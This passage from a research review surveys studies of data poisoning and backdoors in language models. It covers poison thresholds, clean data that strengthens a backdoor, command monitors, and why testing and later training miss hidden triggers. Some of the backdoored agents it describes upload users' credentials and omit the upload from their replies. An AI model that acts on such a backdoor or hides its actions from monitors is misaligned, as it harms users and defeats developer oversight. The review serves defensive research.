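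Fine-tuning allowed a stronger test, because researchers could keep the model the same and vary the amount of data a hundredfold. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public service, both for harmful requests and for switching from English to German. For the language switch, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to succeed more than 80% of the time at every dataset size. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

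Clean data did dilute the poison slightly in fine-tuning. When the researchers fitted formulas to their results, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grew roughly as $\log \log n$, where $n$ is the dataset size. This function grows very slowly. According to the formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by about 17%. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

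Other factors mattered far more. The German backdoor needed 20 to 90 poisoned examples, depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. It also took more poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo comply with harmful requests than it did for Llama, and nobody outside OpenAI can say why, because OpenAI has not published the details of its training service. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple payload under one set of conditions, and a developer can't treat it as a general safety limit.

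### Why doesn't the clean data wash it out?

A likely reason is that ordinary clean examples don't contradict the backdoor. If the trigger is a rare phrase, almost no clean example contains it, so adding a hundred thousand more gives the model almost no evidence about how to respond when the phrase appears.

When poison has no trigger, clean data covers the same inputs and counteracts it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attempt to make models prefer one entity over another in all circumstances. In a very small model, the preference rose by 3 percentage points when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. Instruction tuning then removed about 40% of the effect at the two lower rates and 60% at the highest, and it removed more in larger models. General damage to a model's quality also depends on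 the share of poisoned data, according to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026). The absolute number of poisoned examples therefore seems to matter most when the poison has a distinctive trigger.

Some theoretical work suggests that triggers are easy to learn. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy*, analyse a very simple classifier and conclude that a network that learns its own features can pick up a fainter trigger from rare examples than one whose features are fixed. This result is consistent with an attack needing a near-constant number of poisoned examples, but doesn't imply it.

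During training, a model processes a batch of examples, adjusts its weights once (a gradient step), and moves on to the next batch. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same batches, the model had to see more of them before the backdoor worked. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps that include poison, rather than a certain number of poisoned examples. Ten poisoned examples in one batch would then provide only one such step. They noticed this effect only at high concentrations, which they don't expect in a realistic attack, and they leave the hypothesis for others to test.

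Training on clean data after the poison weakens a backdoor, but slowly. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the German backdoor into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, until it worked almost every time. They then continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. How quickly the success rate fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three cases to compare, the researchers draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

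The kind of clean data matters more than the amount. Tens of thousands of ordinary examples mixed in with the poisoned data barely affected the backdoor's success rate. To imitate safety training, the team trained the backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo models on German questions with English answers, which directly oppose the payload. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate to below 30%.

### A more complicated payload

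Gibberish and German are easy for a model to produce. Anthropic said it was unclear whether more complex behaviours would follow the same pattern. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex behaviour that is closer to what a criminal might want.

Researchers fine-tuned small Qwen3 models to work as agents that run commands on a computer. Once the date in the system prompt reached a chosen year, the agent ran the command the user needed, plus one written to send the user's credentials to a fictitious outside server. The fully trained models did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main tests none of their replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers put the same upload into the original model's context, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The poisoned models had learned to leave it out just by imitating replies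 that described only the legitimate work.

Pallakonda and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. It never met that threshold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, but often did with about 1,000 or more.

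They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share doesn't. The claim about number is well supported, since a large share couldn't make up for too few examples, but the data don't establish that share is irrelevant. The backdoor installed in none of the 18 runs with a poisoned share below 15% and in 21 of the 24 runs with a share above 55%. Success tended to rise with the share, apart from a dip in the middle that could easily be luck. The amount of clean data also varied only fourfold, so these runs can't show whether 1,000 poisoned examples would still be enough among 100,000 clean ones. The fine-tuning experiments with Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo are much better evidence that clean data offers little protection.

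The minimum of 750 is also about ten times the number GPT-3.5-turbo needed to switch to German. The more complicated payload may explain the difference, but the trigger was also harder, because the model had to tell one year from several others in the clean examples. The models and the standard of success also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

Near the boundary, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost the same, so a developer could not have told from the loss which runs had gone wrong.

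The clean data clearly kept the backdoor conditional. The table covers the 63 runs in which the backdoor was successfully installed. A run counts as conditional if the payload appeared on at most 2% of requests without the trigger.

| Clean examples | Runs with the backdoor installed | Runs that stayed conditional | Median rate of the payload without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
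| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Clean examples kept the backdoor hidden, though a developer might expect them to dilute the poison. With few clean examples, the model learned to upload credentials on nearly every request, whatever the date. Such an agent is dangerous, but somebody would soon notice. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoors stayed conditional on their triggers, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority.

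### Catching the tool call

Pallakonda and colleagues also tested four ways of detecting their backdoor. The most practical one checks each command before the agent runs it, without inspecting the training data or the weights. A small classifier screens every command and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request called for them. The classifier alone caught every malicious command but wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding the language model reduced that to 1.73%, and the system still caught every malicious command.

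All 3,181 malicious commands had the same payload, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor can detect one attack in many different conversations, not how it would handle other attacks. A smaller language model, used as the judge, allowed two uploads because the users happened to be asking about cloud credentials at the time.

A second method, available to anyone who has the weights, is to give the model ordinary requests while making its output more random than usual. At the highest randomness setting, the backdoored models produced the upload in 2% to 4% of these tests without any trigger. A model trained only on the clean examples never did so in 12,000 attempts. But the researchers searched the output for a command they already knew, and a real defender would have to recognise an unfamiliar one as malicious.

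The third method compares how far fine-tuning has moved the weights. By one measure, the poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original as models trained on the clean half of the data. The defender has to train a clean model with the same recipe for comparison. A model hub could perhaps do this if the publisher described the recipe honestly. The fourth method, standard benchmarks for safety and truthfulness, didn't separate poisoned models from clean ones.

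### When clean data creates the backdoor

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor as well as hide it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned examples had no visible effect by themselves but produced a strong backdoor when the researchers added clean examples. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another by training on output that seems unrelated to it. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only responses made up entirely of numbers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned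 fresh copies of the model and gave them ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story.

After training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean examples added to the same 5,000, it answered in German 72% of the time when the user was called Michael, and never for anyone else.

The extra training steps that came with the larger dataset don't explain the result. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples for just as many steps, the rate stayed at 0%. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the rate reached at most 4%, and those few German answers were about as common for other names.

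Another test varied the share of poisoned examples in a dataset of 30,000. The rate of German answers rose from 0% with no poison to 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, then fell back to 0% when all of them were, so the attack failed once no clean examples remained. The exact shape of this curve is uncertain, because a second set of runs gave only 36.7% at 30% poison.

Subliminal learning usually requires both models to start from the same weights, so Clarke and colleagues looked for the effect elsewhere.

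In one experiment, the poisoned examples were obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, again given to a user called Michael. Earlier work had found that training on such names can make a model adopt a 19th-century persona in general conversation. After training on 600 of these examples, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names for other users raised this to 71.9%. Clarke and colleagues found that the language model scoring the answers was lenient, but the rate stayed low for users with other names.

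In a third experiment, researchers trained a model on 970 examples of an assistant gaming the criteria for a task under a system prompt that asked it to. Developers use such prompts in the hope that the model will connect the bad behaviour with the request and behave well otherwise. After training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with normal ones, leaving about 194 bad ones, the rate rose to 15.7%.

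### Why contrast helps

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example in the German experiment contains both the task of continuing a list of numbers and the name Michael. Either feature might account for the trait, but because they always occur together, the poisoned data can't show which one goes with German.

Training favours small changes to the weights. The network represents the task strongly because it affects the whole prompt and response, while the name is only one word. A slight adjustment to how the model handles number lists is therefore enough to fit the data, and the name has almost no effect. A later conversation with Michael contains no list of numbers, so the model doesn't answer in German.

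The clean examples include the same task without the trait, so the task can't explain the trait, and only the name is left. Because the name also occurs in conversation, the trait now appears there too.

In mathematical terms, the researchers use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Let $n_p$ be the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and let $q$ measure how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The expected share of the trait that the model connects with the trigger is

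$$
L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.
$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ come from the penalty, which acts like $a$ extra examples of the task and $c$ extra examples of the trigger, all without the trait. Since the task is the stronger feature, $a$ is much smaller than $c$. The term $c/n_p$ is large when there are too few poisoned examples, and the last term is large when there is too little contrast. A large value of either term can keep $L$ near zero.

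For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With $q = 1$, the formula then gives these values:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |

The constants are arbitrary, and $L$ is only assumed to rise and fall with how often a model speaks German, so these aren't predictions of that rate. But the pattern matches several of the results. When the researchers removed the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. When they replaced the clean number lists with Alpaca's general instructions, which corresponds to a $q$ near zero, the rate was also 0%. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned the backdoor from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400.

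Measurements of the internal states of two of the trained models support the same conclusion. In the model trained only on poisoned examples, the internal state shifted slightly towards German for every name, but not enough to affect the answers. In the model trained on the mixture, it shifted about six times as far for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

The formula fails in other cases too, as the researchers acknowledge. It implies that poison alone never works, yet a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean data. The formula also doesn't account for batches. With only 500 poisoned examples, adding more clean data eventually weakened the backdoor, apparently because most batches then contained no poison. Clean data can therefore dilute the poison when the amount of poison is close to the minimum.

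### Do the results conflict?

Clean data made almost no difference in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, but it was decisive in those by Clarke and colleagues. However, Souly and colleagues never tested fine-tuning without clean data. For every harmful request with the trigger and a harmful answer, their dataset contained another without the trigger and with a refusal. In the German version, the clean examples were ordinary questions with English answers, which also showed the model how to respond without the trigger. Even the smallest of those datasets had about ten clean examples for every poisoned one.

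In the regression formula, the last term almost vanishes once there is plenty of matching clean data, so $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. The number needed to reach a given $L$ should therefore be nearly constant. This removes the apparent contradiction between the two studies, but it is only a plausible explanation, because Clarke and colleagues didn't fit their formula to the earlier results.

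The tests also differed in how far the behaviour had to generalise beyond the training data. Souly and colleagues trained and tested on harmful requests, while Clarke and colleagues trained on lists of numbers and tested on conversation.

In an experiment with a small image classifier, clean data helped a backdoor spread to inputs that were never poisoned. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". Without clean pictures of those digits in training, the classifier called nearly every patched 0 to 4 a 7, but it also did this to 83.5% of the unpatched ones. Adding clean pictures corrected the errors on unpatched digits, so it only made the behaviour conditional on the patch, much as clean data did for the agents that uploaded credentials. On the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the researchers never poisoned, the patch worked 9.8% of the time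 without the clean pictures and 60.5% with them.

Examples of risky financial advice had a different effect. They made the model misaligned even without clean data, and adding clean data removed the misalignment from ordinary prompts but not from prompts containing the trigger. It is hard to say how common the stronger effect is outside these experiments because, apart from the image classifier, the evidence comes from two small language models and data that the researchers built themselves.

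### Screening examples one at a time

Many defences score each training example and discard the worst. If the absolute number of poisoned examples decides whether a backdoor forms, the share of poison a filter removes is a misleading measure of its success. A filter that catches 95% of 1,000 poisoned examples leaves 50, about the number at which poisoning began to work on GPT-3.5-turbo. The filters that Wan and colleagues and Yan and colleagues tried sometimes left far more than 5% of the poison.

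The fairly sharp thresholds also help defenders. In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to work, but 100 were not. Even an imperfect filter can therefore defeat an attack completely if it brings the number below the minimum. However, the developer doesn't know how many poisoned examples the data originally contained, or what the minimum is for a payload that nobody has identified.

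Homeopathic learning raises a more basic problem because an individual example may have nothing wrong with it. A list of numbers for Michael is a correct response to a harmless request. A quality rater has no reason to mark it down, a search for German words would find none, and a word-frequency test has no labels to compare.

Testing a batch of data by training a model on it can also miss a backdoor. Suppose a developer buys 5,000 examples from a contractor, fine-tunes a trial model on them and finds nothing unusual. Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 number lists would have passed that test. The developer would then add the batch to a much larger collection of similar examples from other sources, the step that made their backdoor appear. A more informative test would use the mixture the developer intends to train on, but it would be far more expensive, and the developer would have to repeat it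 whenever the mixture changed.

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify where data came from, such as a template only one supplier uses, before mixing it with other data. This makes sense because deleting the names eliminated the backdoor, but they haven't tested it as a defence, and the method can't remove a trigger that is part of what the user is asking about. Examining the dataset as a whole may not be enough either, since *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack that got past unrealistically strong defences of this kind.

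Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes complementing screening with audits of the finished model and tamper-proof records of everything that goes into training. If a developer discovers a backdoor, the records would help them find its source and retrain without it, even if every example had looked harmless.

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. It also argues that attackers were limited more by the difficulty of getting any documents into a training set than by the number they needed. Both points are reasonable, but inspecting the model only helps if the tests include the trigger. For example, the model trained on Clarke and colleagues' full mixture answered every test question in English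 unless the user was called Michael.

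## Why can a backdoor stay dormant through testing and further training?

A backdoor can go unnoticed in testing and everyday use because its trigger may never come up. Benchmarks don't reveal it either, because the model learned ordinary behaviour alongside the backdoor and scores normally. Further training could destroy a backdoor without anyone knowing it was there, but the clean examples don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them directly teaches the model to stop responding to it.

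### How many random tests would find the trigger?

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that an evaluation typically uses hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. If $p_i$ is the probability that prompt $i$ produces a certain behaviour, the chance of seeing that behaviour at least once in $n$ prompts is

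$$
1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).
$$

Suppose that one prompt in a million contains the trigger, that the payload always follows, and that a tester draws prompts at random from the same traffic. Each test then has a 0.000001 chance of setting off the backdoor. The chance that 100,000 tests all miss it is

$$
(1 - 0.000001)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.905,
$$

so about nine out of ten testers who ran that many tests would find nothing.

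| Random tests | Chance of missing the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% |

Meanwhile, a service that receives a billion prompts a day would set off the backdoor about a thousand times daily.

These figures are optimistic. If the payload appears only half the time when the trigger is present, the chance that 100,000 tests miss it rises to 95%. The tester also has to recognise the payload, which is easy if the model switches to German but hard if it writes a slightly unfair paragraph.

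The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the prompts the model will receive later. An attacker who knows the trigger can type it at will, however rare it is in ordinary traffic. The trigger's frequency can also vary greatly between users. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used file paths containing a particular company's name as a trigger. Such paths are presumably common on that company's computers and rare everywhere else, so a tester outside the company could easily miss a backdoor that its staff would activate every day.

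Even a familiar topic can be rare in a general test. Seven of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions mention Joe Biden. If a tester drew a thousand prompts at random from a similar mix, there would be an 87% chance that none mentioned him, and one slanted answer among a thousand would probably go unnoticed.

*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price and colleagues, 2024) examines the extreme case, a trigger tied to events after the model's release. A tester can put a later date in a prompt, but can't write realistic prompts about news that hasn't happened yet. Until those events happen, the trigger never appears in real prompts, so random testing won't find it, however many tests are run.

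Jones and colleagues try to forecast the risk across a large set of prompts from a small test. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it doesn't do so on the first attempt, and extrapolate from the riskiest ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

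That approach probably works poorly for backdoors. If a trigger is exact, a few prompts are very likely to produce the payload and nearly all others almost never do, so a small sample may show no upward trend to extrapolate. A loose trigger might leave more of a trend, because partial matches sometimes work. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites a newer method that tests models in realistic conversations. The method's developers also acknowledge that direct testing can't measure very rare behaviours precisely.

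### Why are benchmark scores normal?

A benchmark could reveal the payload only if its questions happened to contain the trigger. Otherwise, the score reflects the model's ordinary abilities, which it learned from clean data just as an unpoisoned model would. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), some models produced gibberish after a trigger, but when the trigger was absent, the predictability of their text was indistinguishable from that of unpoisoned models.

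A model fine-tuned on poisoned data can even score higher on a test than one fine-tuned on clean data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, once with 100 of them poisoned and once with none. On 100 easy science questions, the original model got 95 right, the poisoned model 75 and the unpoisoned fine-tuned model only 50. The researchers suggest that the poisoned dataset did less damage because it was more varied, and note that scores fell partly because models stopped answering with a letter.

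Task scores can stay normal even while the backdoor is active. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to send a user's private data to an outside server when a trigger appeared. The agents could leak the data and still complete the task, so their success rates stayed normal. When the researchers changed the payload so that the agent left for another website, the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A payload that interferes with the task is therefore easier to notice, if the test includes the trigger.

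Planting a backdoor clumsily can also damage a model enough to lower its benchmark scores. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter coding model solved 101 of 300 software problems before the researchers planted a backdoor and 20 afterwards. Anyone who compared it with the original would have known that something was wrong, but not that the cause was a backdoor. Two smaller models, which had solved none of the problems, improved slightly.

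### What clean training does to a behaviour it never uses

Further training changes the weights, so it might seem bound to disturb a backdoor sooner or later. Whether it does depends on what the training process measures. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights. Supervised training on $N$ clean examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a response $y_i$, tries to reduce the loss

$$
L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).
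$$

The loss is low when the model gives the correct responses a high probability. A similar quantity describes the backdoor:

$$
L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) = -\,\text{average of } \log p_\theta(\text{payload} \mid \text{input with trigger}).
$$

A low loss on examples that pair the trigger with the payload means a strong backdoor. The developer doesn't know the trigger or the payload, so they never calculate this loss. If none of the clean examples contains the trigger, two models that respond identically to those examples have the same clean loss, even if only one has a backdoor. Training therefore doesn't directly favor the model without it. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that the clean objective alone then drives the updates.

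The backdoor can still change, because the model uses the same weights for everything. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights would increase that loss fastest, and training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Call the two gradients $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{bd}}$, and the learning rate $\eta$. After one clean step, the new weights are $\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{clean}}$, and Zhan and colleagues use a standard approximation for the effect on the backdoor:

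$$
L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{bd}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}}.
$$

If the gradients are at right angles, the product $g_{\text{bd}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}}$ is zero and a training step on the clean task leaves the backdoor unchanged. The step weakens the backdoor if the product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive.

Small side effects of clean training steps can add up and weaken a backdoor. In an invented example, a backdoor starts with a loss of 0.01, which corresponds to a 99% chance of producing the payload. If each clean step adds 0.02, the loss after 50 steps is 1.01 and the chance is $e^{-1.01}$, or about 36%. After 150 steps it is about 5%. If the clean steps didn't change the loss, the chance would still be 99%.

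Gradients change during training, so Zhan and colleagues don't use the approximation to predict a whole training run. But at the start of clean training, the product was negative for the ordinary backdoors in all three of their models, and all three backdoors did become much weaker.

Reinforcement learning can miss a backdoor for a similar reason. The model attempts tasks, and training favours whatever earned a reward. If the trigger never appears in those tasks, the model never produces the payload, so training can't reward or penalise it. Boisvert and colleagues gave a poisoned agent three passes through 200 clean customer-service tasks, with a reward for completing each one. Its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. Their reward might not have discouraged the leak even if the trigger had been present, because an agent that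 leaks data and completes the task still earns the full reward.

### A backdoor that survived every stage

Hu and colleagues, whose study 凤凰网 reported on in November 2026, followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands. The backdoor's payload was a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

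The researchers tried two triggers, the company's file paths and a string of rare characters. They gave the agent each test prompt 32 times. The table shows how often the payload appeared at the end of training, averaged over three runs. It covers only the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents.

| Parameters | File path: at least once in 32 attempts | File path: per attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string: per attempt |
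|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure of about 92% is therefore the share of prompts that set off the backdoor at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that an attacker gets many chances and needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent with many users, but the risk on a single request was closer to 51%.

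Activations were also concentrated in certain prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of activating the backdoor on each attempt, roughly 40% of prompts would have activated it at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. Repeating one test prompt many times is therefore a poor substitute for trying many different prompts.

Without a trigger, the backdoored models almost never produced the payload. It appeared in none of the answers to a standard set of terminal tasks and in at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. Unpoisoned models never produced it.

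These tests are less informative about the file-path trigger. Its test prompts asked for software to be set up and sometimes mentioned a remote set-up script, so a command to download and run something was a natural answer. For the rare string, the researchers excluded download and installation requests. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the prompts rather than the triggers. The trigger-free tests that Hu and colleagues describe used ordinary terminal tasks, so they don't show whether a set-up request with another company's path would also have activated the backdoor.

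Clean training failed to remove this backdoor and at first made it much easier to activate. Right after pretraining, the file-path trigger worked at least once on an average of 30% of prompts across the three runs of the largest models, and on only 1.3% in one of those runs. Supervised training raised the average to 92%, and the later stages hardly changed it.

According to Hu and colleagues, the backdoor probably stayed dormant after pretraining because the model didn't yet know the format of a conversation with a user. Supervised training taught it that format, which allowed the planted association to appear. A developer who tested the model before this stage might have found very little evidence of the backdoor.

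The attack needed a lot of poisoned text. Hu and colleagues say the lowest poisoning rate they tried, 0.0005%, amounted to 2,500 documents, which implies about half a million at their main rate. With 2,500 documents, in a single training run, the rare string still worked at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents was for making a model output gibberish, and it doesn't apply to a command that has to survive three more stages of training.

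### Backdoors that faded

According to later papers, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove planted backdoors. In several other experiments, however, backdoors faded considerably.

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding models so that a comment in a program made them upload a file of credentials. The backdoor worked every time at first. After 3,000 training updates on clean records of solved software problems, it worked 8% of the time in the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in the one with 7 billion and 7% in the one with 30 billion. More training on the same data weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model further but did not eliminate it.

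Cui and colleagues found that representative earlier attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a backdoor for harmful requests into Llama at the start of fine-tuning, then continued with only harmless instructions that did not contain the trigger. After about 100,000 of these, the attack success rate was close to zero. Enough clean training can evidently weaken a backdoor greatly as a side effect, even if some backdoors fade only slowly under clean pretraining.

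Training that contradicts the payload can work much faster, as it did with GPT-3.5-turbo. Souly and colleagues trained a Pythia model with the German backdoor on 2,000 German questions with English answers. The attack success rate fell almost to zero in 250 training steps, whether or not they had first trained the model to follow instructions. The examples didn't need to include the trigger. They taught the model to answer in English even when the question was in German, which evidently overrode the backdoor too.

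Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a similar explanation. They planted three backdoors during pretraining, one to produce gibberish, one to repeat the user's private prompt and one to comply with harmful requests. The first two survived supervised and preference training, but the third didn't measurably survive. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, so it directly trains the model against complying, whereas ordinary instruction data has little bearing on whether the model produces gibberish after a strange string.

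But the harmful backdoor hadn't vanished entirely. When the trigger was present, the models often wrote incoherent text instead of refusing or answering usefully. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which were pretrained only briefly, may not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour. A more capable model might have kept that behaviour.

Boisvert and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a backdoor can survive further training on clean data. They heavily poisoned agents for customer service and web browsing, then trained them on thousands of clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% for customer service and at 100% for browsing, even though the browsing agent's clean data came from the same source as its poisoned data.

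It is unclear why Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors lasted when those of Zhan and colleagues faded. The share of poison doesn't obviously explain it, since half of the examples that planted the backdoor were poisoned in both the customer-service agents and Zhan and colleagues' models. However, Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it happened at any point in a task, which can take many steps, while Zhan and colleagues sampled one reply to each prompt. An agent with several opportunities to misbehave will score higher on the first measure. The amount of clean training and the payloads also differed.

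In Zhan and colleagues' models, reinforcement learning had little effect on what remained of the backdoors after supervised training. Over 150 steps, the activation rates went from 8% to 7%, stayed at 20%, and went from 7% to 8%. In a test with the trigger near the start of the agent's work, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Zhan and colleagues say that reinforcement learning "can even amplify" a backdoor, but they acknowledge that they don't know whether the increase is reproducible. With 100 test prompts, a difference of six activations could easily be chance. Reinforcement learning may have had little effect because it was much shorter than the supervised stage.

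A partly faded backdoor is harder for testers to find. If the trigger appears in one in a million random prompts and the payload follows only 7% of triggers, a test of 100,000 prompts would miss the backdoor more than 99% of the time, compared with 90% if the trigger always worked. An attacker who knows the trigger can keep trying. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, 50 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success, though the clustering in Hu and colleagues' results suggests that the chance would be lower if the attacker repeated one prompt.

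### Do size, design and stage of insertion matter?

The best-supported factor in whether a backdoor survives further training is whether the clean data contradicts the payload. Training on data that directly contradicted the payload quickly removed Souly and colleagues' German backdoor, and Zhang and colleagues' harmful backdoor was the only one of the three that safety training overwrote. Training on unrelated data had much less consistent effects. For instance, Xu and colleagues' instruction backdoors mostly survived fine-tuning on other tasks.

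Hu and colleagues found that the average success rate rose with model size for both triggers, at least with the more effective documents, although individual runs varied enough to overlap. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. This is a conjecture, because the larger models may have learned the association better in the first place. Tests after pretraining can't separate the two explanations, because the models couldn't yet hold a conversation.

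In other studies, model size had no consistent effect. Zhan and colleagues' rates of 8%, 20% and 7% follow no trend, though their largest model came from a newer family and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts but saw no clear pattern in the other attacks, and they called the effect of size an open question. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4-billion-parameter model, but frontier models are far larger than any they tested.

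In the same study, the backdoor's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some imitated conversations in which the trigger led to the payload, while others described the connection in ordinary prose, as technical documentation might. At 4 billion parameters, the file-path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts when the poisoned documents were prose and 3.2% when they were conversations, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. For the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and zero.

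It is therefore well established that design matters for this payload and these models, but not why. Hu and colleagues propose that the prose gave the models something like a factual belief, which clean training never corrected, while the conversations taught a habit that new conversations overwrote. They didn't test this directly. A defender's filter that looks for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective prose documents.

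Attackers can also prepare a backdoor to survive later training. When Zhan and colleagues did this with their 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor worked 74% of the time after clean supervised training, compared with 20% without the preparation. The fading of ordinary backdoors therefore gives little reassurance about a model whose supplier expected buyers to train it further.

The evidence is thinnest on whether the stage of insertion matters. Hu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors during pretraining, while Boisvert and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues planted theirs in models that already followed instructions. These studies also differ in payload, amount of poison and later training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of timing. Souly and colleagues varied where the poisoned data fell within fine-tuning. Twenty poisoned examples planted a backdoor when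 they came at the beginning but not at the end, even though the early backdoor had to survive all the clean training that followed. The researchers have no good explanation for this.

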